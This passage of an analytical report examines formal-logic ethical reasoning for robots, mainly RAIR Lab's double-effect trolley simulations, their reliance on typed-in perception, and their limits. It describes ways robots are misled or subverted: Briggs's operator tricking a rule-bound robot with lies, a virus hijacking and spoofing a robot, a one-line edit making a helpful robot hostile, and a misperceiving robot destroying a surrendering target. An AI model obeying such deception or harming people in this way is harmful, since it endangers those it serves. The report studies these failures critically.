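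The figures don't show how the time grows with the number of formulas, because 38 and 39 are nearly the same. They also depend partly on luck, because F1 and F3b succeed when the prover finds *no* proof. Part of the 0.57 seconds is therefore the time the prover took to run out of things to try, and with a richer set of formulas it might never run out. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect to have efficiency problems eventually. They suggest building a library of common proof patterns, and they are "cautiously optimistic" because people who verify software manage the same difficulty.

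There is also no baseline. In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote that they could not compare their reasoner directly with other provers because no similar reasoner for DCEC existed. They planned to isolate parts of the logic for benchmarks. They also listed as a requirement that a reasoner be able to *find* the most ethical action in a situation. The trolley runs don't address this, since a person picked the action and the program checked it.

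Whether four seconds is fast enough for a robot depends on how long a moment lasts, which the model doesn't specify. If a moment were one second, the trolley would reach the switch after three seconds. The checks for the switch case alone take between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds, depending on how much of the 0.57 seconds belongs to that case, so the robot would have less than a second left to pull the lever. If a moment were ten seconds, it would have plenty of time.

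### What people typed in

The program started from a complete description of the railway and of the agent's moral situation. People supplied:

- the tracks, the positions of the three people, and the law that moves the trolley;
- the rules that a collision kills and that hitting P3 in the push case stops the trolley;
- the action to check, and whatever moral ranking F1 consults;
- the utility function, the threshold and the horizon;
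- the agent's duty to save P1 and P2, its belief that it has this duty, and its knowledge of the situation.

The program used these to work out where the trolley is at each moment, who dies, what the agent intends, and whether the rescue still happens without P3. A person could do the same by hand in a few minutes, which makes the result easy to check but also means that nearly all the moral content was already in the inputs.

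The duty matters most, because the agent's good intention comes from it. Taken literally, it requires that P1 and P2 never die, but this causes no problem in a scenario this short. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say they would ideally like the agent to derive the duty from more basic premises. They defend writing it in by comparing it with experiments on people, in which the participants "are asked explicitly to save the persons".

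The experiment the cases come from asked people whether causing the harm was permissible, so that description doesn't fit it well. The difference affects F3a. Someone judging a stranger's choice at a switch isn't told what the stranger intends and has to guess, probably from the situation. The program omits this step. A version that derived the duty from a general principle, such as "prevent deaths when you can", would need an explanation of why the principle yields a duty towards the two people on track 1 and what it requires towards P3.

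The written-in duty also fits badly with the group's later rules. The 2017 paper's rule that intentions come true covers only intended *actions*, but the version Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published in 2018 covers anything an agent intends. Under the 2018 rule, if the agent intends that P1 and P2 never die, both people survive even if nobody touches the switch, which contradicts the simulation without the action. The 2018 paper acknowledges that its rule ignores agents who fail to carry out their intentions, which includes an agent who does nothing in a trolley problem.

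### The experiment behind the cases

The trolley cases come from *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), a psychology study that used a website to collect judgments from a large number of people. Each dilemma offered a choice between acting and not acting, and either choice would save some lives and lose others. Hauser and colleagues found that participants' judgments agreed with double effect, and that this agreement varied little with gender, age or education. But most participants could not give a justification that accounted for their judgments, which is the "dissociation" in the title.

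Unlike most of the participants, a theorem prover can show the steps behind its verdict. But if people can't state the principle they are using, the doctrine of double effect is the researchers' description of their answers, and another principle might describe them just as well. A program that reproduces the answers doesn't help to choose between these principles.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people judged the central figure in a dilemma of this kind differently depending on whether it was a human or a robot. So a robot that matches people's verdicts about a human bystander might still not do what people want from a robot.

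The 2007 study used 19 trolley problems and described four in detail. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two of these, with two people on the main track instead of the original five. They note that the exact number doesn't matter for the computation as long as it is more than one.

### The harder test

A reader's summary of the study, *Houser, Marc et al* (2007), describes the two detailed cases that were left out. This report calls them the body case and the weight case. In the body case, the agent diverts the trolley so that it hits and kills one person, which delays it long enough for the others to get out of the way. In the weight case, a heavy weight stops the diverted trolley, but one person standing in front of the weight dies.

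The body case is a much better test of a program than the switch and push cases, which differ from each other in many ways. The pusher touches someone, moves him from a safe place into a dangerous one, and redirects nothing. A program with the single rule "never push anyone" would get both verdicts right. In the body case, the agent only turns a switch, touches nobody, and kills a person who was already on the track. The only difference from the ordinary switch case is that the rescue depends on the trolley hitting him.

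Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that, according to most philosophers and the empirical studies, turning the switch here is permissible, although double effect does not allow it. This seems to conflict with their use of the same study as evidence that people's choices adhered to the doctrine. Both claims can be true if people follow the doctrine on most problems and depart from it on some. In that case, agreement with human judgment, one of the paper's two reasons for automating the doctrine, is weakest in the cases that isolate the condition about means.

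Philosophers had known about the difficulty for decades. In 1985, Thomson introduced a similar case in which the side track loops back to the main one. Many philosophers have since taken it to refute the idea that double effect explains people's judgments about trolley cases.

Working through the clauses by hand shows what the program should do in all four cases. In the body case, deleting P3 removes the obstacle, the trolley keeps its speed, and the others die, so F4 forbids the diversion. In the weight case, the weight remains after the deletion, so F4 permits the diversion.

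| Case | Verdict with F1 to F4 | Verdict without F4 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Permitted | Permitted |
| Push | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Body | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Weight | Permitted | Permitted |

People permit the switch, forbid the push and permit the body case. Neither column has that pattern.

### Does the program cover triple effect?

Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to deal with the body case. It rests on a distinction between doing something *in order to* bring about an effect and doing it *because* the effect will come about. In her example, a host wants to throw a party so that everyone can have fun, but wouldn't do it if it meant cleaning up alone. The host goes ahead because the guests will feel indebted and help, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

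Kamm treats the body case in the same way. The agent turns the trolley to get it away from the people in front of it. That would be pointless if the trolley reached them anyway, so the agent turns it only because it will hit the person on the side track, but not in order to hit him. Pushing P3 has no such separate aim, since it helps the others only by putting his body in the trolley's path.

The 2017 paper says that C4 "subsumes" triple effect and claims to present the first computational simulations of triple effect. The claim about C4 is right in the sense that an act permitted by double effect should also be permitted by triple effect, which is less strict. But Kamm's doctrine exists for the acts on which the two disagree, and for those acts C4 yields the verdict she was trying to avoid.

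The simulations also don't show that the program applied triple effect rather than double effect, because both doctrines permit the switch and forbid the push. Other researchers had already addressed triple effect in logic programs for trolley problems before 2017, so the claim to be first is doubtful.

DCEC has only one intention operator for representing Kamm's distinction, but the way the demonstration assigns intentions is a bigger obstacle. In the push case, the only intention the prover derives is that P1 and P2 never die. If someone encoded the body case the same way and with the same duty, the prover would derive the same formula, so no test of the agent's intentions could tell the two cases apart. The program would first need an account of how an agent's aims shape its plan, so that "put P3 in the way" appears among the pusher's intentions and "hit P3" doesn't appear among the bystander's.

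Govindarajulu and Bringsjord returned to the subject in 2018 with Matthew Peveler in a seven-page conference paper, *Toward Automating the Doctrine of Triple Effect* (listed in RAIR Lab, 2022). The same group had reported simulating the doctrine a year earlier, so the word "Toward" suggests that they no longer thought C4 had settled the matter.

### When the agent is the one who dies

The group had already worked on self-sacrifice, which F4 also forbids. According to the RAIR Lab, the group presented a formal model of it at a robot-ethics conference in 2017 and published the model as a book chapter in 2019.

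In the toy railway version of the soldier on the grenade, an agent alone on the bridge jumps onto position 3 of track 1 and stops the trolley with its own body. The sum is +5 with a horizon of 10, the same as for the push, and F4 forbids both actions.

Govindarajulu and colleagues restate the exception for harm that the agent knows will affect only itself, and this exception gives the right answer for the jump. The agent must still not intend any bad effect, so an agent that wanted to die and used the trolley as an excuse would fail that condition.

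Strictly read, the exception applies only when all the bad effects fall on the agent. If the sudden stop breaks a passenger's wrist, the jump is forbidden again, however many people it saves. A more natural rule would require only that the harm used as a *means* fall on the agent, and would count the broken wrist when weighing the good effects against the bad.

It also treats honest mistakes inconsistently. The revised C1 and C2 depend only on what the agent *believes*, but the exception requires *knowledge*, which is always true in DCEC. A jumper unaware of the passenger would be excused for getting the sum wrong but not for overlooking the wrist.

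The exception also depends on the starred symbol for "myself", since an agent that didn't realize it was the person on the bridge would not be sacrificing itself in the relevant sense. Govindarajulu and colleagues include self-reference among their requirements for any logic of ethics. In the same paper, they give a proof algorithm for a simplified calculus that lacks self-reference and so cannot state the exception.

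## What the demonstrations assume about perception

The trolley program received everyone's position as a formula, and in the prisoner story Robert also received a formula stating that the sparkbot in its grip was a prisoner. A deployed robot would have to get such facts from its sensors, and if one of them is wrong, a correct proof can still lead to a wrong act.

### From camera to formula

A camera delivers a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The prover needs something like holds(prisoner(*s*), now), where *s* names one particular sparkbot. At least seven judgments lie between the two:

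| Judgment | What it takes |
|---|---|
| There is an object here | Separating it from the floor and the background |
| It is a sparkbot | Telling it from other small wheeled machines |
| It is the sparkbot Robert caught a minute ago | Following it over time, even when something blocks the view |
| It belongs to the enemy | Markings, a message or somebody's word |
| It has stopped fighting | Interpreting its behaviour |
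| Robert has control of it | Sensing the grip, and knowing what the sparkbot can still do |
| It counts as a prisoner under Robert's orders | Applying a rule to all of the above |

If the Nao found and gripped the sparkbot without an operator's help, its software must have handled at least three of the seven items: the object, its type and the grip. Neither the akrasia paper nor the double-effect paper reports how often a robot got any of the seven right.

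The hardest judgment is probably whether the sparkbot has stopped fighting. A sparkbot with a flat battery, one that has surrendered and one that is waiting for Robert to turn away could all look the same in a photograph. Small error rates also add up across the seven judgments. If each were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all seven would be right about 93% of the time. At 95% each, this falls to about 70%.

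### When every agent sees everything

In 2015, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, made an explicit assumption about perception. For simplicity, they let every agent perceive every event and every state of affairs. In the calculus this takes the form of rules that apply to any agent *a*:

```
holds(f, t)    →  P(a, t, holds(f, t))
happens(e, t)  →  P(a, t, happens(e, t))
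```

DCEC already contained the reverse principle, that whatever an agent perceives is true. Together, the two principles make "Robert perceives that the sparkbot is a prisoner" true exactly when the sparkbot is a prisoner. Robert can't be mistaken about this, and he can't fail to perceive it even when a wall blocks his view.

Under these rules, no agent can fail to perceive an event. Even someone who was out of the room when an object moved perceives the move. This is odd in a calculus that grew out of work on false beliefs.

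Such simplifications are normal in a first model, but the example that Bello and colleagues chose, which is about sabotage, depends heavily on this one. A virus stays inactive until a robot has identified an injured comrade and formed the intention to help him. It then takes over the robot's actions and makes it attack him. In the simulator, the robot can either hand the man a medical kit or push him off a ledge into a pit of lava.

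In the first run, the robot cannot tell its own actions from imposed ones. It attacks, and a rule for inferring intentions from behaviour then yields contradictory intentions to help and to harm. For the second run, Bello and colleagues added an ownership test. A result counts as the robot's own doing if the robot formed the intention, perceives itself acting on it, and knows of no other event that would have produced the result. The attack fails this test, and the robot shuts itself down.

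The robot detects the virus by perceiving that it is attacking someone. A virus that controls the robot's arms might also control the readings from them, and the data would then show the robot handing over a medical kit instead. Bello and colleagues mention spoofing as a threat to existing unmanned systems, but their rules make spoofed perception impossible by definition. Their proof that the robot would notice a hijacking applies to a robot with perfect knowledge of its own movements, and gives no reason to expect the same of one whose sensors the attacker can reach.

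### A perfect reasoner with wrong inputs

Gordon Briggs of Tufts University had already described the general problem in 2012, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. He imagined a robot that contains a perfect ethical reasoner in a sealed box. The robot still has to turn its raw perceptions into the morally relevant details that the reasoner needs, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. If it gets one of these details wrong, the reasoner's answer will be correct only for a situation the robot isn't in.

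To keep the ethics trivial, Briggs gave an imaginary robot a single rule, which forbids knocking down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator owns every tower in the room except the red one and wants the red one destroyed. A direct order fails, so he tries other ways:

- He steers the robot in front of the red tower and orders it to go straight. The robot has no rule connecting "go straight" with falling cans, so it obeys.
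- The programmers add that rule. The operator announces that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and the robot believes him.
- The programmers make the robot trust its own sensors over what people tell it. The operator says that the former owner has given him the red tower.
- The programmers make the robot disbelieve everything the operator says after an unethical order. This stops the trickster, but it also makes the robot useless to someone who has merely forgotten which tower is which.

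Briggs offered these as thought experiments and reported no trials. They are persuasive because the ethics is so simple that the failures cannot be blamed on the ethical reasoner. The story about the former owner is also the closest to the prisoner case, because ownership and captivity both depend on past events and rules, which a camera cannot see.

Under DCEC's rule for testimony, a hearer concludes only that the speaker *believes* what they said. This is a sensible precaution against honest mistakes, but it doesn't help against lies, because the rule makes the agent assume that every speaker is sincere.

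### A valid proof from a wrong label

Suppose that Robert has orders to destroy any sparkbot that attacks and to hold unharmed any sparkbot that surrenders. A sparkbot gives up and rolls slowly towards Robert with a white light on. Robert's image software has processed many pictures of charging sparkbots and few of surrendering ones, and it labels this one "attacking". Let *d* stand for "Robert destroys *s* now". The prover can then reason as follows:

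| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **B**(robert, now, attacking(*s*)) | The image software |
| 2 | **B**(robert, now, **O**(robert\*, now, attacking(*s*), *d*)) | The orders, which Robert has stored |
| 3 | **O**(robert, now, attacking(*s*), *d*) | The orders themselves |
| 4 | **K**(robert, now, **I**(robert\*, now, *d*)) | Lines 1 to 3, by the rule from obligation to intention |
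| 5 | **I**(robert\*, now, *d*) | Line 4, since known things are true |
| 6 | *d* | Line 5, by the rule that an agent that intends to act now does act |

Every step of the proof follows the 2014 rules, and every line is true. Robert does believe that the sparkbot is attacking, and it does have orders for dealing with attackers. The only false statement is "the sparkbot is attacking", which appears in the proof only as something Robert believes or as the condition of a duty. Checking the premises one by one would therefore reveal no errors, even though Robert has destroyed a sparkbot that it had orders to spare.

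Line 3 requires the duty to be real, but that does not prevent this, because the duty is conditional. "If it attacks, destroy it" is a real order whether or not anything is attacking, so line 3 can be true even when the attack is imaginary.

A check for akrasia wouldn't catch the mistake either, since Robert does exactly what it believes it ought to do.

Suppose instead that the image software records its label with the perception operator, as **P**(robert, now, attacking(*s*)). The label then becomes knowledge, and "the sparkbot is attacking" is stored as true. If a second camera correctly reports a surrender at the same moment, that is stored as true as well. Given the rule that nothing attacks and surrenders at once, the two contradict each other, and the prover can derive anything. The second report should help Robert correct the mistake, but it leaves the robot unable to reason, so the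 calculus needed a way to record a perception as less than certain.

### Five strengths of belief

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, proposed one. They adapted a scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, on which an agent can find a statement:

1. acceptable;
2. supported by some presumption in its favour;
3. beyond reasonable doubt;
4. evident;
5. certain.

Chisholm defined these levels in terms of one belief being more reasonable than another, a relation he left unexplained. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare the probabilities of two statements when both have them. If the probabilities are missing but the agent can prove both statements, the one that is easier to prove is more reasonable. Otherwise, the more reasonable statement is the one the agent could derive after smaller changes to what it already accepts. A conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise,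 and by default the agent may combine only beliefs within two levels of each other.

The important rule for a robot is the perception rule, under which an agent believes at level 5 whatever it perceives. The belief no longer has to be true, which is an improvement, but "attacking" still enters Robert's reasoning as a certainty. Robert's orders are certain too, and a conclusion takes the level of its weakest premise, so his conclusion is also at level 5. If two cameras give contradictory reports, the agent must believe both at level 5, but the system forbids an agent to believe a statement and its negation at the same level.

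The paper illustrates the scale with a lottery and a murder. In the lottery, the agent is certain that one of a trillion tickets will win. For each ticket, it also has some presumption that the ticket will lose. Combining these presumptions gives "no ticket will win" at level 2, which is too far from level 5, the level of certainty, to be used together with the belief that some ticket will win. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that this blocks the contradiction.

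Each level of belief provably implies the lower ones, so the agent also believes "some ticket will win" at level 2. Believing a statement at level 2 means finding it more reasonable to believe than its negation. The agent would therefore have to find this belief and its negation each more reasonable than the other. The contradiction comes from the weakest-premise rule, under which a conclusion drawn from a trillion slightly doubtful beliefs is no more doubtful than the most doubtful of them. The same rule would apply to Robert's seven judgments.

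In the murder example, a detective knows that the owner of a gun committed the crime and that Alice owned the gun earlier. This gives some presumption that Alice did it. If the detective is certain that the gun never changed hands, her guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord typed in all of these facts without using a sensor. They left open how to assign the probabilities, the costs of proofs and the sizes of changes, and they called the system a work in progress.

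A later version of the calculus treats perception more cautiously. Its rules, printed in a 2021 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues, put perceived statements at level 4 on a scale from −6 to 6. However, they assign the same level to a clear view in daylight and a glimpse through smoke.

### Four reports about one building

That 2021 paper is mainly about what a machine should do when its sources disagree. In its scenario, a NATO squad has intelligence that attackers are using an old hospital, which may also contain civilians. The squad sends up drones and uses radar that can see through walls. A program called the adjudicator collects the reports and determines whether destroying the building would satisfy the doctrine of double effect. It evaluates only the clause about net utility, because the paper treats the other clauses as settled.

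The adjudicator uses a new scale with four levels. At level 1, at least one other agent believes the statement. Level 2 requires belief to be more reasonable than withholding judgment, and level 3 requires it to be more reasonable than believing the opposite. At level 4, every agent believes the statement. "More reasonable" now means, roughly, that more agents hold the view. The last column gives the adjudicator's strength of belief that the strike fails the test:

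| New report | Against / undecided / for the strike | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone: nobody is inside | 1 / 0 / 0 | 3 |
| Low-altitude drone, with a software bug: someone is both inside and not inside | 1 / 1 / 0 | 2 |
| Radar: two people are assembling a weapon | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 |
| Low-altitude drone, repaired: they are civilians with a car engine | 2 / 0 / 1 | 3 |

The adjudicator rejects the strike, which is right because the two people in the building are civilians. But one of the two reports against the strike comes from the high-altitude drone, which wrongly reported that the building was empty. Without that mistake, the reports would be tied one to one, and the strength would fall below 3.

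Bringsjord and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the adjudicator weighs the strength of each agent's arguments, but the definition they print only counts agents. Two drones with the same fault would count as two, and a view through a window would get no more weight than a view from high altitude, even though it is better evidence.

The numbers also have problems. After the second report, one agent is against the strike and one is undecided. If a tie is enough for "more reasonable", the strength should stay at 3, and if it isn't, the strength should drop to 1. Neither reading gives 2. The clause also requires a net utility *greater* than γ, but the most favourable finding, attackers and no civilians, is worth exactly γ. If the clause is read strictly, no set of reports could permit the strike.

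The drone with the bug produces a contradiction, which a logic can detect without outside information. The radar's mistake is consistent, like Robert's, and was discovered only because another device happened to have a view through a window.

The authors wrote the reports as formulas, without flying a drone or scanning with radar. ShadowProver took between 2.9 and 3.8 seconds on each report to work out what the adjudicator should believe about the reporting agent. The authors describe the implementation as partial.

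The researchers also raise perception as an objection to their own work, in the voice of a critic who calls it an Achilles heel. They answer that a logic-based agent starts work once other software has turned sense data into formulas, and that they "took liberties" in assuming such software was available. They hope that specialists in perception will supply it. This is a reasonable division of labour, and most AI research works that way. But the specialists would need to know which labels the logic requires and how serious each kind of mistake is, and the paper specifies neither.

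### Weapons that refuse a malicious user

In the same year, the group proposed an application that relies even more on perception. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) suggests building ethical reasoning into guns, or into systems that watch over them. In its example, the shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, the AI would know that the rifle was in the car, rule out self-defence and lock the trigger. If the gunman then attacked people with a knife, the guns of the arriving police would still work, because the doctrine of double effect permits shooting him to save others.

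Two simulations support the proposal. In one, the program proves in under a second that it must lock the attacker's gun, on the principle that killing people is wrong because it cuts them off from all their future goals. In the other, the program takes about three seconds to prove that it must *not* lock a gun that will kill the attacker and save four police officers.

The formal definition of "preventing" requires the AI to know that the person desires a goal and intends to reach it, that he intends an action which will succeed unless something blocks it, and that the AI's own action will block it. A separate list of requirements begins with the person's intentions. Bringsjord and colleagues don't explain how a gun or a camera would detect those intentions, so in the simulations the people who wrote the case must supply them.

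Intentions are hard to infer from movement, since an attacker, a shopkeeper defending himself and an officer out of uniform can all raise a gun in the same way. Mistakes in either direction can do serious harm, and a gun that wrongly locks may get its owner killed. Knowledge in DCEC is always true, so a program that reasons from knowledge of intentions cannot allow for a wrong guess about them.

The paper's closing example is much stronger. It is a suggestion that a car should not start for a driver whose blood alcohol is above 0.08 percent. The law already uses that number and a device can measure it, so the car needs no theory of the driver's mind and little theorem proving.

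In 2024, Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that logic-based AI had a "perception lacuna." After three decades in the field, Bringsjord knew of only a handful of systems that properly joined automated reasoning to attention and perception. The group tries to join them in two of the paper's three case studies, one with a robot called PERI.2 and the other with ARCADIA, a computer model of human cognition that includes attention.

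### Two robots heading for a hole

In Bristol, Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu had meanwhile tested a simpler kind of ethical robot, which Winfield describes in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). The robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hole, and a second robot, standing in for a human, headed straight for the hole. The ethical robot carried a simulator that predicted what would happen after each of its possible actions. If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it took any action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action least dangerous for the human, even at the risk of a collision.

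With one human stand-in, it succeeded every time. The team then added a second stand-in, also heading for the hole, and deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between them. These were the results:

| Outcome | Runs out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Saved one | 16 |
| Saved both | 3 |
| Saved neither | 14 |

The robot had time to save one stand-in, but in 14 trials it saved neither. The videos showed it starting towards one, then turning towards the other and losing the time it needed to save either. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, attributes this to the simulator, which ran continuously and tested around 30 possible actions every half second, so the robot could change its decision twice a second.

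The trials did not test moral perception. The hole was only a marked area of the floor, and Winfield's team told the robot where it was. They also decided in advance that the other robots counted as humans. But the movements were real, no two runs were identical, and the team counted the outcomes. With only 33 runs, the true rate of complete failure could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 59 percent. Even so, the count revealed a fault that nobody had designed into the case.

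The robot failed because it repeatedly made a sensible decision while the situation changed. A proof probably wouldn't have revealed this problem. From the robot's rule and a description of the starting positions, a prover could correctly show that saving either stand-in was possible and that saving one was better than saving neither.

The RAIR Lab treated the result as a problem of reasoning. Its web page describes the Bristol robot as paralysed by indecision and compares such cases to Buridan's donkey, which starves between two equally good piles of hay. In the lab's own version, a robot in a simulator called PAGI World must give medical kits to two injured soldiers but has only one kit. The robot reasons in DCEC\*. It recognises the dilemma and first looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the kit. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose.

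Looking for a third option is an advantage over the Bristol rule, which could only rank the actions on its list. But the donkey is the wrong comparison, because Winfield's robot never stood still between equal choices. It chose, set off and then chose again. A robot that forced itself to choose every half second could dither in the same way, and a rule about when to reopen a decision would stop it. The lab presents its demonstration as a video and doesn't give the number of runs, so its results can't be compared with the 14 failures in 33.

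In 2025, Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were yet in use in the real world and that there probably wouldn't be any for some years.

### Counting trials with today's models

In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues described human-level perception in robots as close to science fiction. General-purpose AI models now take camera images as input and control robots directly. If such a model were asked whether the sparkbot in a picture is surrendering, it would give an answer, so nobody would have to type in the label. Measuring how often the answer is right would take repeated trials, and several groups ran trials of such models in robot bodies and a car in the autumn of 2026.

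The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid with a camera on its head. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and was then tested in rooms with new layouts and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. All nine models steered through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

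In an extra experiment, the testers added a breakable dish and told the models that it was fragile. Seven of the nine models broke it at least once, so correctly telling a model that an object is fragile doesn't guarantee a careful grip. In Robert's case, "hold the prisoner without harming it" is a single action type in a formula, but the arms would still have to carry it out.

Results also depend on the software between the model and the machine. Laurente-Ticong describes a test on real robot arms in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 after the software was changed. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. A success rate therefore measures the model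 and its control software together, as it would for a theorem prover connected to a Nao.

Three researchers let several models drive a real car, a Toyota Corolla, around a course of about 150 metres in a car park, with a person ready to brake. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină*, only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt and at about 1.5 kilometres an hour. Most of the others failed before the end of the first bend. The researchers mainly blamed perception, particularly the difficulty of making out the lane between the cones.

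None of these tests involves a label like "prisoner" or "surrendering", but the same method would work for such labels. Testers could show a robot several hundred sparkbots, some charging, some surrendering and some broken, and count separately how often it attacks one that is surrendering and how often it spares one that isn't.

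## What the demonstrations show about cases their authors did not write

Even a robot that labelled every sparkbot correctly would meet cases that nobody at Rensselaer wrote. How well it would judge them is a matter of coverage, the share of the situations a system may meet in which it gives a right verdict. Someone who watches the trolley program approve the switch may come away thinking that its coverage is good. That takes four claims:

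1. The verdict follows from Γ, the formulas that describe the case.
2. Those formulas are true of the case and leave out nothing that matters.
3. An act that meets clauses F1 to F4 really is permissible.
4. The program also gives right verdicts on most other cases.

If a derivation is valid, its premises are true and complete, and the doctrine is right, then the program got the switch case right. This doesn't guarantee correct answers in new cases, which would also require true and complete descriptions of those cases, a prover that finishes in time, and a doctrine that still gives the right answer.

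The demonstrations give good evidence that their inferences are valid, because the derivations are short enough to check by hand. Their axioms are true by stipulation, because the toy railway exists only as described in Γ. Axioms about a real railway could be false, so someone would have to check them by observation.

The demonstrations give the doctrine itself little support. The program's verdicts match what most people say about two problems, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord knew those answers before they wrote the formulas. Louise Dennis and Marija Slavkovik, two computer scientists who surveyed ethical machines, similarly write in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that DCEC's reasoning counts as correct as long as the concepts people supply capture the values of the community the system serves.

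There is almost no evidence for coverage. Even if somebody had drawn the two cases at random, a program that is right half the time would get both right a quarter of the time.

### When somebody is missing from the description

The railway is simple enough to show the effect of an incomplete description. This example again uses a horizon of 10, compares the switch with doing nothing, and assumes that hitting people on track 2 doesn't slow the trolley. Γ could omit P3, who stands at position 3 on that track, or include him but omit two other bystanders, P4 at position 1 and P5 at position 2.

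| Really on track 2 | Listed in Γ | Gain the program computes | Gain with everyone listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | P3 | +8 | +8 |
| P3 | Nobody | +13 | +8 |
| P3, P4 | P3 | +8 | +1 |
| P3, P4, P5 | P3 | +8 | −5 |

The program permits the switch every time. When P3 is left out, its verdict matches the verdict on the full facts, but for a bad reason. It finds no harmful effects, so it has nothing to check against F3b and F4. A tester who scored only verdicts would count this as a success.

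With P4 on the track, throwing the switch kills two people to save two. The program would approve even if P4 were listed, because it counts moments spent dead and the trolley would have reached P1 and P2 at about the same time anyway. If it counted each death once, the gain would be zero and the program would refuse. With P5 there as well, throwing the switch kills three to save two, but the incomplete description still passes F2, which the full one fails.

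Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that their kind of derivation is non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can cancel an old conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic adding premises never removes one. The event calculus assumes that nothing happens beyond what the description implies, so a proof about the railway with P3 on it doesn't establish anything about the same railway with P5 added.

The input can also omit prohibitions and intentions. The repaired F1, which checks for a prohibition, and F3b are both met when the prover finds no proof. If the railway's rules forbid anyone except the signaller to touch the switch, but nobody typed that rule in, F1 is met. If the bystander turns the switch in order to kill P3, but Γ doesn't record that intention, F3b is met as well, and the program treats him the same way as a bystander who turns it to save lives.

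Leaving out victims, rules or malicious intentions makes the program more permissive. Leaving out a duty makes it less permissive, because F3a requires a proof that the agent intends something good. An engineer would normally want gaps in the harmful facts to lead to refusals.

F3b could be tightened to require a proof that the agent does *not* intend P3's death, since the notation in which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ask a system to expose its intentions covers both "intends" and "does not intend". Without such a proof, the clause would not be satisfied. Somebody would then have to supply the negative facts, as with D5 in the definition of akrasia.

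### What a timeout means

So far the prover has always finished, but first-order logic is undecidable. A thorough search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if there is none. The robot's builders therefore have to set a time limit, and reaching that limit doesn't show whether a longer search would have found a proof.

For F3a, which needs a proof, giving up means refusing to act. For F1 and F3b, giving up looks exactly like success.

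A hypothetical hospital robot has one second to prove that an action is forbidden, and it acts if it finds no proof in that time. It is about to unlock a medicine cabinet. The hospital's rules forbid this only indirectly, because the cabinet is in a quarantined ward, quarantined wards admit only listed staff, and the robot isn't on the list. If the proof takes 1.2 seconds, the robot finds no prohibition and opens the cabinet. On a faster computer the proof takes 0.8 seconds, and the robot leaves the cabinet alone. The slower processor makes the robot more permissive, which surely nobody wanted. Raising the limit to two seconds fixes this case, but a longer chain of rules could cause the same failure.

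Treating every timeout as a refusal is safer in the cabinet cases, but at the switch it means the robot does nothing while the trolley kills two people. The system should report a timeout as "unknown" and follow a separate rule for what to do next, such as calling a person if there is time.

The algorithm that Govindarajulu and colleagues published in 2019 outputs either a proof or "fail". Their description assumes a first-order prover that returns "fail" whenever no proof exists, but no such prover can exist because first-order logic is undecidable. A working version has to limit its search, so "fail" can mean either that there is no proof or that the search reached its limit.

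### A guarantee the logic cannot state

A proof that a robot complies with the doctrine in every situation would remove the need to check individual cases. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this kind of compliance "situation generality" and write it as a formula that begins "for all σ", where σ describes the situation.

The version of DCEC in their paper can generalise over things such as agents, trolleys and moments, but not over situations. A situation is itself a formula, and DCEC can't express "for every formula". The claim that matters most to a buyer, which covers every situation, therefore can't be a goal for the prover.

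A richer logic could express it, but the formula would still cover less than it seems to, because it varies σ and keeps the background axioms Γ fixed. It would cover every situation in a world that Γ describes correctly, but not a railway with a kind of switch that Γ leaves out.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also give a weaker version that DCEC's quantifiers can handle, which fixes the situation and covers all of an agent's actions at all times. As printed, it is still far too strong, because it requires every type of action to pass, including actions the agent never performs. A robot that could push P3 would fail even if it never did. A robot that could scratch its head would also fail, because scratching does too little good to clear the threshold in F2. The formula presumably needs an extra condition so that an action has to comply only if the agent performs it.

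### Three robots and one line of code

Validity can also survive a change in the principle. In the clearest experiment on this, described in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) at Bristol turned a helpful Nao robot into a hostile one by editing a single line of code.

The set-up imitates a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Two Nao robots shared an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, with two marked spots on the floor representing buttons. One robot played a human who didn't know which button was correct. The experimenters gave the other robot the correct answer at the start of each trial. About once a second, this robot evaluated five options: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point at the left or right button. For each option, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming that the "human" would follow its pointing.

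The program then scored each predicted outcome. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) print the formula in an earlier preprint with the same title:

```
q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))
```

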